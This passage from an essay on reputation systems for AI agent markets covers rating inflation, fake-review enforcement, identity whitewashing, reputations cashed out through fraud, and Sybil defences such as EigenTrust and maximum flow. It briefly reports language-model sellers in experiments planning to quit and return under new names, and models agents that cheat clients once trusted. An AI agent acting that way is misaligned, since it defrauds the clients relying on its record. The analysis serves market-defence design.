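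In a 2013 paper, Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels tested remedies for reciprocity in ratings using laboratory markets. They found that reciprocity distorted ratings and reduced trust, and that changing how feedback reached the other party made ratings more accurate and trade more efficient. One remedy is to hide both ratings until both sides have submitted theirs. The home-rental site Airbnb has adopted this, while eBay went further and made its system effectively one-sided.

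Ratings can also rise over time because clients don't want to hurt the people they rate. John Horton and Joseph Golden studied oDesk, a market for freelance work now called Upwork, where ratings rose by more than better work could explain. Clients there were more critical in feedback that freelancers couldn't see. In a later paper with Apostolos Filippas, Horton and Golden describe how this inflation reinforces itself. Once nearly everyone gets five stars, a freelancer can lose work over a four-star rating, so clients feel even more pressure to give five.

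Rating inflation pushes the ratings of good and bad sellers into a narrow band near the top of the scale. In the two-type model, halving all the gaps between ratings has the same effect as halving b from 20 to 10, which was enough to make the milder gamers spread instead of decline. Generous raters can therefore unintentionally let gamers spread, unless buyers learn to pay more attention to small differences.

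### Detection and the law

Platforms look for fake reviews partly by checking who wrote them. People willing to buy a product and praise it on request are scarce, so sellers who buy reviews end up sharing reviewers. Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews* describes research that combined data from Facebook groups with a map of which Amazon reviewers had reviewed which products. Products with fake reviews formed unusual clusters, and researchers could identify them with high accuracy. This method doesn't depend on the text of a review, which a language model can now make convincing.

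A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has prohibited fake reviews since October 21, 2024. It also bars businesses from paying for reviews that express a particular opinion, suppressing bad reviews by intimidation, and letting insiders post reviews without disclosing their connection. According to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), the rule covers AI-generated reviews and star ratings without text. Penalties can exceed $53,000 per violation.

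Enforcement started slowly. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes more than a year with little activity except warning letters to ten unnamed companies in December 2025. In April 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with TruHeight, a seller of supplements marketed as making children taller. The FTC alleged that the company's employees had written several thousand five-star reviews, that customers had received free or discounted products for writing others, and that bots had posted praise from fake social-media profiles. In May, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it had advertised fictitious local repair firms and posted five-star reviews of them.

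Companies can pay far less than the maximum penalty. At $53,000 each, 2,000 fake reviews could in theory bring penalties of more than $100 million. TruHeight's final order imposes a $4 million judgment, but the company and its two founders have to pay only $750,000 because, according to the FTC, they can't afford the rest. That sum also covers false health claims. In signalling theory terms, a penalty deters fraud only up to the amount a cheat can pay.

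A much larger settlement followed in November, when the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million over allegations that it had misled customers about reviews, delivery times and the origin of its cotton. Shein did not admit liability (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*), but the order prohibits it from suppressing negative reviews. Because the settlement also covers the delivery and cotton allegations, it isn't a good guide to how much a company would pay for review fraud alone.

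The FTC has been more lenient towards a toolmaker. In 2024, it banned Rytr, an AI writing assistant, from offering a service that generated reviews. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the FTC later set the order aside after deciding that its complaint didn't meet the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Businesses that post fake reviews still risk prosecution under the rule, but they may find it easier to get tools for writing them.

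### What should carry over to AI agents

Findings about incentives should carry over best, because the operators of AI agents are also people and companies trying to make money. An operator whose agent is new or has just had bad reviews has the same reason to buy positive reviews as a struggling restaurant. A well-known operator, like a hotel chain, has less to gain and more to lose. Badges should also most affect agents near the threshold for earning one. Software can probably aim at a measured target more precisely than an eBay seller can.

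Selection is likely to matter more among AI agents than it did on eBay, where sellers improved because it was easy to do so. An operator can often change a prompt even more easily than a seller can improve its service, but can't fix the underlying model's weaknesses without switching to another model, which may cost too much. Closing an agent is also easier than giving up a livelihood, and operators can copy a successful agent but not a successful eBay seller. Sellers who were about to leave eBay let their service slip slightly, and operators who can replace an agent's identity may be similarly tempted.

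Retaliation depends more on the market's design than on human temper. It can arise wherever the party being rated can hurt the rater with a bad rating in return, so it should be a risk if agents buy and sell under the same score. A client with no score to protect can complain freely. Rating inflation depends more on human feelings. An operator can tell a purchasing agent to apply a fixed standard and ignore the effect on the seller, although language models trained to be agreeable may not do this reliably.

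To fake reviews on Amazon, sellers needed real people to order products, wait for them and write reviews, and had to refund the purchase price. This limited the supply of fake reviews and left clusters of reviewers that researchers could find. Fake ratings of AI agents may need no human reviewers at all. An operator could use each reviewing account for a single job and then discard it, so its agents would have no reviewers in common. But blockchain registries publish every rating and the address it came from, so outsiders can search for other patterns without a platform's permission.

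Legal deterrence looks weakest against small, anonymous operators. The FTC could name TruHeight's founders in its order and make them pay, but someone who runs agents from a few blockchain addresses may be impossible to identify, may live in another country and may have nothing to seize. It is also unclear how far a rule about consumer reviews applies when both the client and the seller are software, and no case has tested this yet.

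## Abandoning, selling and replacing an agent's identity

A bad rating deters an operator only if the operator cannot escape it. An eBay seller with a ruined record could register again with a new email address. The operator of an AI agent can start over even more easily, by opening a new account, copying in the old prompt and taking jobs again within minutes. In some experiments, language-model sellers have planned to leave and return under a new name. Buyers can protect themselves by distrusting newcomers, but this also penalizes those who have done nothing wrong, who may be the majority.

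### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much of this distrust a market needs. In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Both get 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other player loses 1. After each round, some players leave and the same number arrive. Anyone can look up what a player has done under a name, but a new name is free, and a player who takes one looks exactly like a new arrival.

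If names were permanent, players could cheat anyone who had broken the rules in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else. If players can change names freely, a rule-breaker can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players could deter this by all cheating forever once anyone has cheated, because a new name doesn't protect the cheater when everyone is punished. But then a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation permanently. Friedman and Resnick therefore assume that players occasionally make mistakes, and look for rules that sustain cooperation despite them.

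Under one such rule, called paying dues, veterans cooperate with one another but sometimes cheat newcomers, who accept this. A veteran who took a new name would be treated as a newcomer again.

The dues have to be large enough to cancel the gain from cheating, which is 1. Let α be the share of players who leave each round, which is also the share of newcomers, and let q be the chance that a veteran cheats a newcomer it meets. A newcomer meets a veteran with probability 1 − α, and being cheated costs it 2, because it gets −1 instead of 1. It also misses the extra 1 that a veteran can make by cheating a newcomer, which comes up with probability α. Starting again therefore costs q × [2(1 − α) + α], or q(2 − α). A cheat pays this only if it is still in the market next round, so without mistakes honesty is the better choice if

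(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1.

When 10% of players leave each round, veterans have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. A player who starts again then loses 1.11, and a 90% chance of that loss just offsets the gain of 1 from cheating. An honest newcomer loses about 1.05 in its first round and recovers half of that later by cheating other newcomers. Its net loss is about 5% of the 10 it could have earned over an average stay of ten rounds. If players stayed for four rounds on average, the loss would be 14%.

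Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population. Veterans must be better off than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again. Transferring income from newcomers to veterans creates that gap with the least waste. Restricting newcomers to small jobs wastes more, because nobody gains what the newcomers lose. If dues were charged only after a round in which someone cheated, newcomers would still nearly always have to pay, because with 1,000 players who each make a mistake 1% of the time, only about one round in 23,000 passes without a mistake.

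In practice, the dues imposed on newcomers are milder. A new eBay seller may have to accept lower prices, and newcomers who traded *Magic* playing cards online had to send their card first. Coinbase's x402 catalogue has a similar effect when it ranks new listings low, because the work then goes to established listings.

### Entry fees and names for life

A market could instead charge an entry fee and let veterans trust newcomers. If all players were alike and the market divided the fees among its members, honest players would get their money back on average. But players who plan to stay only briefly would lose money, and a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude poor honest players.

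Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with rich players who care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. If 10% of players leave each round, a fee would have to be about 111 to stop the rich from cheating and returning. A poor player can expect to earn only 10 before leaving, so it would stay out of the market. The same conflict arises in a market that serves both one-cent data requests and large contracts.

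Friedman and Resnick's other remedy gives each person a single free pseudonym for life in each market. They use an analogy to explain how it can be kept private. A woman seals a letter containing her new pseudonym in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. An intermediary checks that she hasn't had a pseudonym for this market before, then signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. She can now prove that the pseudonym is her only one in this market, though the intermediary never saw it. "Blind signatures" do the same thing cryptographically. The intermediary might still guess who she is if a new pseudonym appears just after her request, so she should wait a while before using it.

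Players could still use ordinary names, but others would treat anyone who did as a cheat, so everyone would choose a pseudonym for life. Cooperation then becomes nearly complete without dues or fees. The punishment need not last as long as the name, since players in the model cheat an offender for only one round.

### When a good reputation is worth cashing out

Every meeting in Friedman and Resnick's model has the same stakes, so a cheat with an excellent record can take no more than one with a mediocre record. In real markets, a good reputation brings in more and larger jobs, which give a cheat more money to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem, with blockchain agent markets as its main example.

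An agent's record has a level, meaning how good its ratings are, and a maturity, meaning how much recent evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1, and together they determine how much business clients give the agent. In the numerical version, business is the square root of the product of level and maturity, so an agent with perfect ratings but a maturity of 0.04 gets a fifth of the maximum.

In each period, the agent either works honestly or cheats. If it works honestly, it earns a fee on its business and chooses how much effort to put in. Effort is costly but improves its future ratings. If it cheats, it takes a large share of the money entrusted to it, pays to re-enter the market and starts again with almost no reputation.

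The choice is easiest to calculate when reputations change so slowly that an honest agent's business stays constant. Let v be the money that clients entrust to the agent each period, f its fee and θ the share it could steal. Let β be the value today of a dollar earned next period. Staying honest forever is worth fv + βfv + β²fv and so on, which adds up to fv/(1 − β). The agent cheats if

θv − re-entry cost + value of starting again > fv/(1 − β).

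Gatta and colleagues set the fee at 6% and the share an agent can steal at 70%. If the largest agent handles $10,000 per period, their other settings correspond to a re-entry cost of $500 and a fresh start with $100 of business per period. The formula then gives these values:

| Money handled per period | Honest, β = 0.9 | Cheating, β = 0.9 | Honest, β = 0.95 | Cheating, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
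| $1,000 | $600 | $254 | $1,200 | $314 |
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,554 | $12,000 | $6,614 |

At β = 0.9, the small agent stays honest and the large one cashes out, with the switch at about $4,460 of business. Each extra dollar entrusted to an agent adds 70 cents to what it can steal but only 60 cents to the value of its future fees. At β = 0.95, the same dollar adds $1.20 in future fees, so the large agent has more reason to be honest than the small one. A better reputation therefore increases the temptation to cash out when θ is greater than f/(1 − β), and reduces it when θ is smaller.

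This matters for AI agents because β depends on how much future business an operator expects. Gatta and colleagues set β closer to 1 where clients arrive more often. An operator who thinks a rival's next model will make its agent obsolete has less future income to protect, and the danger would be greatest with the agents buyers trust most.

Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, with reputations that change over time. Patience made agents honest over a wider range of reputations. In general, so did having to start again under a new name instead of keeping the old name and a damaged rating, even though whitewashing is supposed to help cheats. An established agent has a lot to lose by starting again, but one fraud may lower a long-standing rating only slightly. For example, if each period's feedback has a weight of 10%, a fraud rated zero lowers a rating of 0.90 only to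 0.81.

The simple formula predicted the agent's choices well when reputations changed slowly. It became less accurate as ratings responded faster to new feedback, and a better reputation then made cashing out more tempting for some agents and less tempting for others. The settings are illustrative, and the model follows a single agent whose clients rate it truthfully. It shows when cashing out would be profitable, but not how many real operators face those conditions.

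### What a stake costs an honest agent

The same model includes stakes. Suppose the large agent in the example above must deposit 10% of the money it handles, or $1,000, and loses the deposit if it cheats. At β = 0.9, cheating is now worth about $5,550. If locking up the deposit costs 3% per period in lost returns, honesty is worth $5,700, so the agent stays honest. But it gives up $30 of its $600 fee income every period, even if it never intended to cheat.

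If locking up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can make cheating relatively more attractive to the busiest agents, because it reduces the profit from honest work. Under Gatta and colleagues' assumptions, this effect never turns an honest agent into a cheat when reputations change very slowly, but they warn that it might if the cost of the stake exceeded the agent's fees.

Stakes may also lower the quality of honest work. Effort brings an agent more business later, but that business is worth less if the agent has to back it with a deposit. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for agents that always stay honest, a larger stake never increases effort and may reduce it. Effort also tends to rise as an agent's record matures. It tends to fall as the agent's ratings improve, because there is less to gain from improving them further. Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest stake that prevents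 cheating, and suggest paying interest on it.

### Running down a name, or selling it

There is some evidence that human sellers neglect their reputation before they leave a market. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed the histories of eBay sellers. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales growth fell from 5% to −8%, and the next negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first had. Sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave. Just before leaving, sellers who left received more negative feedback than their lifetime average.

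This fits a seller who cashes out, but also one whose business is failing for other reasons and who can no longer keep up with orders. In an earlier version of the study, Cabral and Hortacsu note that sellers with bad records may return under another identity. They also note that eBay users could take a shortcut to a good record by collecting positive feedback as buyers before they started selling.

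An operator that wants to leave can also sell its name. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2002) finds that this can keep owners honest until they leave. An owner about to retire normally has little reason to protect a reputation, but will keep working hard if a buyer will pay for it. In the model, older owners have as much incentive to make an effort as younger ones.

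Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, proves that if customers can't see names change hands, there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. If only good firms bought them, customers would trust good names completely, and a bad firm could profit by buying one. In the 2002 model, more able owners can't outbid less able ones for a name.

*Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) examines which names firms prefer to buy when "competent" firms can choose to work hard and "inept" ones can't. Competent firms are most likely to buy an average reputation and build it up. Inept firms prefer to buy a high reputation and use it up, or to buy a low one. So a top rating that was recently sold may deserve more suspicion than an average one that was.

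These results apply to agent markets if operators can sell identities secretly. In the ERC-8004 registry, each identity is a transferable token. Transferring it leaves a public record, but an operator could instead hand over the private key to the account that holds it, and the agent's customers would see no change.

Publishing sales also has a drawback. According to an early summary of *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, the market for names can collapse if ownership changes become public, which would remove the retiring owner's reason to work hard. Filipovich (2000) doubts that this would be much of a loss, because in that work's models trade in names never improves the quality of what sellers deliver and sometimes makes it worse. A market for names would also let cheats avoid the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, since they could buy someone else's good name instead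 of starting again as newcomers.

### What a rating describes when the agent changes

An AI agent can change completely without being sold, while its name and rating stay the same. Its operator may switch to a cheaper model or rewrite the prompt, and the company that supplies the model may update it without telling anyone. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) compares such an agent to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced it plank by plank. The paper cites an index of AI agents in which most run on three model families, so one supplier's update could change many rated agents at once.

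An agent's average rating is slow to reveal a change of model when the agent has a long record. If an agent has averaged 0.95 over 200 jobs and its operator switches to a model that earns only 0.75, the average is still 0.91 after 50 more jobs and 0.85 after 200 more. If each new rating instead counted for 5% of the updated score, the score would drop to 0.77 within 50 jobs, but a few unlucky reviews would also hurt an honest agent more.

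Vial and Zurita (2013), in *Reputation-Driven Industry Dynamics*, include such hidden replacements in a model of ordinary firms. Customers know that a new firm may take over an old name, but they can't see when it happens. A firm abandons its name once its reputation is worse than a newcomer's. More frequent hidden replacements raise a newcomer's reputation and lead firms to drop a name sooner after it disappoints customers. If the same holds for AI agents, frequent model updates should make operators quicker to abandon names.

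Hu and colleagues go further and argue that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to language-model agents, because it requires someone who persists over time and cares about losing it. An agent's character is easy to switch, its memory can be wiped, and the agent learns nothing lasting from a bad review. They would replace ratings with constant monitoring and rules that software enforces before an agent can do harm.

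Hu and colleagues are right that a score may describe an agent that no longer exists. Their claim about punishment is weaker, because the operator receives the money and can change the agent's behavior when ratings fall. Selection can also work without the agent caring about its score. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, but payments still changed which prompts survived. Hu and colleagues accept that today's services have operators who can bear the consequences, but they expect responsibility to weaken as agents hire other agents or run without an owner.

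Friedman and Resnick prove that newcomers have to pay dues when names are free. In their ten-round example, those dues reduce players' earnings by about 5% compared with full cooperation, so the claim that cooperation collapses if names are free overstates their result.

### Tying names to software or to people

Some proposals would tie an agent's name to its exact configuration, so that any change to its model, prompt, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset its rating. Hu and colleagues favour this approach and point to work on cryptographic proofs that could confirm a configuration is unchanged without revealing it.

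It is hard to decide which changes should erase an agent's rating, since its memory may change after every job. If every small repair did so, honest operators would avoid repairs or remain newcomers. In Friedman and Resnick's model, losing a record has the same effect as one participant leaving and a new one arriving. If departures and resets together meant that a quarter of all names were new each round, newcomers' dues would consume about 14% of the payoff from full cooperation. A less drastic option would be to keep the old rating but show buyers when the agent's underlying model changed and how clients have rated the agent since.

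Other proposals tie the name to a person or company. Hu and colleagues describe a plan by Alan Chan and others for permanent identifiers, like aircraft tail numbers, that would list who deployed an agent, its safety certificates and its past incidents. "Know Your Agent" schemes would adapt the identity checks banks run on customers. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose a new kind of company that AI systems would run but people would own, so that someone could always sue it.

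Hu and colleagues object that a tail number works because inspectors must recertify a modified aircraft, whereas an operator can modify an agent in secret. This is a serious problem for buyers trying to predict an agent's behavior. It matters less for whitewashing, because the operator who made the change would also have to keep the bad record. A market may need both kinds of link, one to tell buyers what they are hiring and one to stop operators from abandoning a bad record.

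Naming operators has drawbacks for people who behave well. Friedman and Resnick point out that people with AIDS might not join an online support group if others could identify them. A company might not want its agent's record to show competitors what it is buying. Identity checks also act as an entry fee. Ramji and colleagues' figures imply that the average x402 provider took in about $120 over 157 days, so a $50 check would use up more than two-fifths of that.

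Friedman and Resnick's pseudonyms for life would avoid most of the privacy problem, but the scheme depends on each person having only one. An honest company may run 50 agents, and a dishonest operator can set up 50 companies or pay strangers to apply for pseudonyms. The market would need a single record for each operator, shared by all its agents, and some way to find out who controls each agent. Non-transferable tokens have a similar gap, because an owner who can't sell the token can still sell the company or the key that controls it.

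### Names die, operators survive

If operators drop names with bad reputations but stay in the market, the market can appear to improve even though the work stays the same. In Vial and Zurita's model, inept firms change names more often than competent ones, so the reputation of each generation of names improves as it ages. But Vial and Zurita assume that the total number of competent firms is fixed. They cite Ryan McDevitt's study of plumbing firms, in which those with worse or shorter records were more likely to change their names or leave.

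The earlier market of 100 translation agents shows the same effect. Half produce acceptable work 95% of the time and the other half 75% of the time. Suppose the platform delists 25 of the careless identities, and their operators return the next day with the same agents under new names. The 75 surviving identities average 88%, up from 85% for the original 100. But if workloads are still equal, clients get the same quality as before. In the Price equation, the covariance between quality and survival is positive for identities and zero for operators.

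Dues restore some selection, because a renamed agent gets less work for a while. Suppose an established agent gets 100 jobs a round, a newcomer gets 40 in its first round, and careless agents make twice the profit per job, as in the earlier two-type model. If the platform takes four rounds to catch a careless agent, its operator averages 85 jobs a round across successive names. Those jobs are as profitable as 170 done carefully, while a careful operator gets only 100. If the platform takes two rounds, the equivalent falls to 140. If it catches every careless agent in the first round, the equivalent is 80, and careless operators earn less than careful ones.

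The platform could instead make dues last longer. If newcomers got 40 jobs a round for four rounds, a careless agent caught by the end of the fourth round would never reach full workload, and its operator would again get the equivalent of 80. With three rounds of dues, the operator would get 110 and still come out ahead. Dues therefore have to last about as long as the platform takes to detect bad work. An honest newcomer would lose 240 jobs over the four rounds, up from 60 under the shorter dues.

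Long dues also slow the spread of good agents. An operator who launches ten copies of a careful agent under new names faces dues on all ten. The operator can avoid these dues by sending more work to the agent that already has a good rating. A market that relies on heavy dues to control whitewashing will therefore tend to concentrate work under a few old names, even if newer agents do it just as well.

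## Fake identities that rate their own operator's agent

Newcomers' dues protect a market only if a new identity has to earn its record from real customers. An operator can avoid this by running many identities, with one selling translations and the rest posing as its satisfied clients. No reputation formula that treats all accounts alike can rule out this kind of Sybil attack. The stronger defences therefore start from accounts that a buyer already has reason to trust. They limit what fake clients can achieve, but they also make honest agents without connections to those accounts harder to find.

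### Why an open market can't count its participants

Many computer networks guard against faulty machines by asking several of them the same question and accepting the majority's answer. An average rating similarly relies on honest raters outweighing a few dishonest ones. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), pointed out that this protection fails when one party can pose as many different parties, which is called a Sybil attack. A trusted agency could certify that each identity belongs to a different party. Douceur showed that without such an agency, a network can rule out Sybil attacks only if its participants have similar resources and coordinate closely, which is unrealistic in a large open network.

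A hypothetical registry requires every new account to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer an hour. This test counts participants correctly only if they all have similar computing power and the registry tests every account at the same moment. An operator with 1,000 times as much computing power could open 1,000 accounts in that hour. If accounts could take the test at different times, one ordinary computer could open another account every hour.

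According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Douceur gives no way to ensure that certification grants each party only one certificate, and in practice someone has to check this by hand or in person. That would be slow and expensive in a market where operators launch agents in minutes.

### Copying the whole market

Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric reputation formula is Sybil-proof, so a market without certificates cannot solve this with a cleverer symmetric formula. A formula is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, so that renaming the accounts would not change the scores. Sums and averages of ratings are symmetric, and so are many more elaborate methods.

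The proof has an attacker copy the whole market. Suppose a market has 200 accounts, and the attacker's agent ranks 50th. The attacker opens 200 new accounts, matches each one to a real account, and has them rate one another exactly as the real accounts did. Because the market now consists of two identical halves, a symmetric formula must give the real top agent and its copy the same score. The attacker owns the copy, so it now has an agent tied for first place without having done any work.

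Few attackers would need to copy a whole market, since a handful of fake clients can raise an agent's average rating. But copying one would be cheap. On x402, an operator that pays its own accounts gets the money back and loses only the transaction fee, which Ramji and colleagues put at 1.7 cents on average. Reproducing a market with 10,000 payments would cost about $170.

The solution is to give up symmetry by treating some accounts as special. A score can start from a particular buyer and count only the opinions that the buyer's experience supports, or it can start from a short list of accounts that everyone trusts. Every agent in the fake half of the market then gets a score of zero, because no special account has dealt with anyone in it. If scores start from the buyer, two buyers can see different scores for the same agent.

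### Starting from trusted accounts

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) presents EigenTrust, the best-known method that starts from a trusted list. It was designed for file-sharing networks. The score sᵢⱼ is the number of good downloads member i has had from member j minus the number of bad ones, with negative values set to zero. Dividing sᵢⱼ by the total of i's scores for all members gives cᵢⱼ, the share of i's trust that goes to j. Because these shares add up to 1, a member can't gain influence by submitting huge ratings.

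The network then repeats one calculation until the scores stop changing:

new score of j = (1 − a) × (sum over all i of score of i × cᵢⱼ) + a × pⱼ

Here p divides a total of 1 among the trusted accounts and is zero for everyone else. The formula describes a random walk through the network. Each step usually goes to a member that the current member trusts, but with probability a it returns to one of the trusted accounts. A member's score is the share of time the walk spends at that member.

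To see how this limits a ring of fake accounts, suppose honest members mistakenly place 1% of their trust in the ring, whose accounts trust only one another. If a is zero, the wanderer eventually enters the ring and never leaves, so the ring ends up with all the trust in the network. If a is 0.2, the ring's share m settles where

m = 0.8 × [m + 0.01 × (1 − m)],

which gives 3.8%. The number of accounts in the ring doesn't appear in the equation, so adding another thousand makes no difference.

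EigenTrust limits the benefit of a Sybil attack but doesn't remove it. If the attacker had a single account that passed its trust back to honest members, its share would be only 0.8%. By circulating trust among its own accounts, it gets nearly five times as much. EigenTrust also depends on keeping attackers off the trusted list.

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations with three trusted members. When 40% of the network belonged to a malicious group, about 87% of downloads were bad if members chose sources at random, compared with about 10% if they used EigenTrust. Much of that 10% came from honest mistakes.

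The attackers did better when they divided the work. Some malicious members shared only good files and used the reputation they earned to vouch for others that shared only bad ones. With 500 good uploads, the group could spread about 5,000 bad files, twice as many as when each member shared both kinds. In an agent market, an operator could similarly run one excellent agent mainly to recommend the operator's careless agents. The excellent agent wouldn't get bad ratings, because its own work is good.

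When Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 20 honest members, always downloading from the highest-rated source eventually gave nearly all the work to a single member, and that member changed from run to run. Choosing sources in proportion to their scores spread the work much more evenly and kept out bad files just as well.

Members without a score got 10% of downloads so that they could build a reputation. An attacker could flood this pool with fake newcomers, leaving honest newcomers almost no downloads. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making each newcomer solve a puzzle that computers can't solve. This would be little use in a market of AI agents, because honest newcomers couldn't solve the puzzle either.

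### Maximum flow on a small graph

In a maximum-flow reputation system, each link between accounts has a capacity, and an agent's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the buyer.

Suppose a buyer trusts Ana up to 10 and Ben up to 6. Ana trusts an honest translation agent up to 8, and Ben trusts it up to 5. The agent scores 13, because 8 units of trust can flow through Ana and 5 through Ben. A dishonest agent has done a little real work, so Ana trusts it up to 3 and Ben up to 2, and it scores 5.

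The dishonest operator now creates 1,000 fake accounts and gives every link among them a capacity of 1,000. This doesn't raise the agent's score, because all flow to the fake accounts still has to pass through the links of 3 and 2. Those two links form a "cut" that separates the buyer from the dishonest operator. By a standard theorem, the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest such cut. To score more than 5, the operator has to persuade the owner of a real account to trust one of the operator's accounts.

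This limits each identity's score but not their combined score. The operator can have its agent vouch for ten fake sellers, each of which then also scores 5. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that maximum flow is Sybil-proof by Cheng and Friedman's tests, since no fake can outscore the operator's original agent, but that the fakes' combined score can grow without limit.

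How jobs are routed determines whether the combined score matters. A buyer that always picks the top agent will choose the honest translator, which scores 13, but one that picks in proportion to score will give the operator's eleven sellers 55 of every 68 jobs, or 81%. Splitting into many sellers wouldn't help the operator under EigenTrust, because the fakes would have to share a fixed amount of trust. A market designed to spread work around, as Kamvar and colleagues recommend, therefore shouldn't combine proportional routing with plain maximum flow.

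### The limits of trusting a friend's friend

In some networks, members do jobs for one another without charging. *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011) studies systems that track how much work each member has done and received, so that others can refuse to help free riders. Fake identities are more dangerous here than in ordinary reputation systems because each one can use any credit it receives to get work from other members.

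Suppose Jon has done ten jobs for Iris, so she gives some weight to his reports. Jon reports that Kim, a stranger to Iris, has done a job for him, and Iris does one for Kim in return. Jon could make the same report about a fake account. Iris cannot tell that account from Kim's, so she does a job for it even though it has done no work. Once the account has used up its credit, Jon can create another.

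Seuken and Parkes prove that an attack of this kind exists for every tally that ignores accounts with no links, treats accounts alike regardless of name, lets a single report raise a stranger's score, and gives members no reason to lie about real work.

Stannat and colleagues found a flaw in the proof, and Seuken and Parkes agreed. Stannat and colleagues restored the result by also requiring that a second fake not reduce the first one's score. Jon had to do ten real jobs before Iris would listen to him, but under this condition he can keep adding fakes without doing more real jobs.

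They also worked out what would prevent this. The main requirement is that the strangers Jon vouches for can't have a higher combined score than one of them could have alone. Together with several other conditions, this limits the total reputation the fakes can gain. It also penalizes honest newcomers, because five good agents that Jon introduces would have to share the score that one could have alone.

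Another remedy, from Seuken and Parkes, is to recalculate each score with every possible small group of accounts left out in turn, and keep the lowest result. A fake that relies on one or two accomplices loses its credit when the calculation leaves them out, but so does an honest agent that only one or two members have tried.

### Anduin, which builds trust from payments

Ramji and colleagues apply maximum flow to x402. Their system, Anduin, treats a payment as a sign of trust in the provider, so it needs no ratings. It uses only their 157-day record of 66 million payments. To recommend a provider to a buyer, it looks for other customers of the providers the buyer already uses, then checks where else those customers spend money.

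Suppose a buyer has spent $4 with a weather service. Two other customers of the weather service also use a mapping service that the buyer has never tried. One has spent $8 with each service and the other $1 with each. Anduin has three ways to score the mapping service:

- Plain maximum flow gives it 4, because the buyer's own $4 limits everything that follows.
- The summed version lets each customer draw on the buyer's $4 separately. The larger customer contributes 4 and the smaller one 1, for a score of 5.
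- The amplified version also counts the buyer's $4 once per customer but pools the total of $8. The larger customer can use all of it, so the score is 8.

An attacker that creates fake customers still can't create payments from the real buyer, so its fakes have to spend money at providers the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove for all three versions that the attacker's score can't exceed the amount its fakes spend at those providers, however many fakes it has.

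They tested the versions on 813 buyers who later tried an established provider for the first time. For each ranking, they checked how often it had put that provider first, then calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to put its own agent near the top of all 813 buyers' lists:

| Ranking | Put the buyer's next provider first | Cost of first place | Cost of top 5 | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
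| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 | $310 |
| Customers in common with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $138 | $50 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 | $898 |
| Summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $1,420 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 | $554 |

The second row is collaborative filtering, the method behind "customers who bought this also bought". The amplified version predicted buyers' choices almost as well and was 23 times as expensive to manipulate. The cost of manipulating it, $8,259, is 20% of the $41,331 the 813 buyers had spent. Plain maximum flow was much worse at picking a winner because it produced ties for 78% of buyers.

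These figures apply only to first place. Getting into the top 25 of an average list of 381 providers costs 1.3% of the buyers' spending, which is 11 times the cost under collaborative filtering. An attacker can also choose its targets. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could take first place on its list for $291, or 2.3% of that spending. The attacker would recover the $291 if the buyer then spent a few hundred dollars on bad work before noticing.

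The calculation also counts everything the fakes spend as a loss, but they receive what they pay for. An operator that needs weather data anyway can buy it through several accounts and improve its agent's score at little extra cost.

The amplified version has a more serious gap. Its proof assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker's agent, but a careless agent may have plenty of real customers. In the example, the mapping service would score 4 if the $8 customer were its only one. The second customer raises the score to 8 just by being counted, whatever it spends. The owner of the mapping service could therefore double its score with one fake customer that pays each service a cent, plus fees. In the summed version, the same fake customer would add no more than about a cent to the score. The summed version predicts choices slightly less well but may be safer against agents that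 have both real and fake customers.

Finally, the test measures whether a ranking predicts where buyers will spend money. It doesn't measure whether they were satisfied.

### AgentValve, which limits how much a buyer can lose

Anduin ranks providers but doesn't limit how much a buyer then pays them. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses maximum flow to set such a limit. It was partly a response to a study that flagged most reviewers in public agent registries as possible participants in coordinated campaigns.

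In AgentValve, every link has a capacity in money, and a payment goes through only if the links between buyer and provider can carry the full amount. Suppose Ana's agent trusts Ben's up to $10, and Ben's trusts a translation agent up to $6. If that is the only route, Ana's agent can pay the translator at most $6. A $5 payment reserves $5 on both links, and no other payment can use that capacity until the buyer gives feedback or the deadline passes. Good feedback frees the $5 and creates a new $5 link directly from buyer to provider. Neutral feedback, or none by the deadline, frees the $5 without creating a link. Bad feedback removes $5 of capacity from every link along the route.

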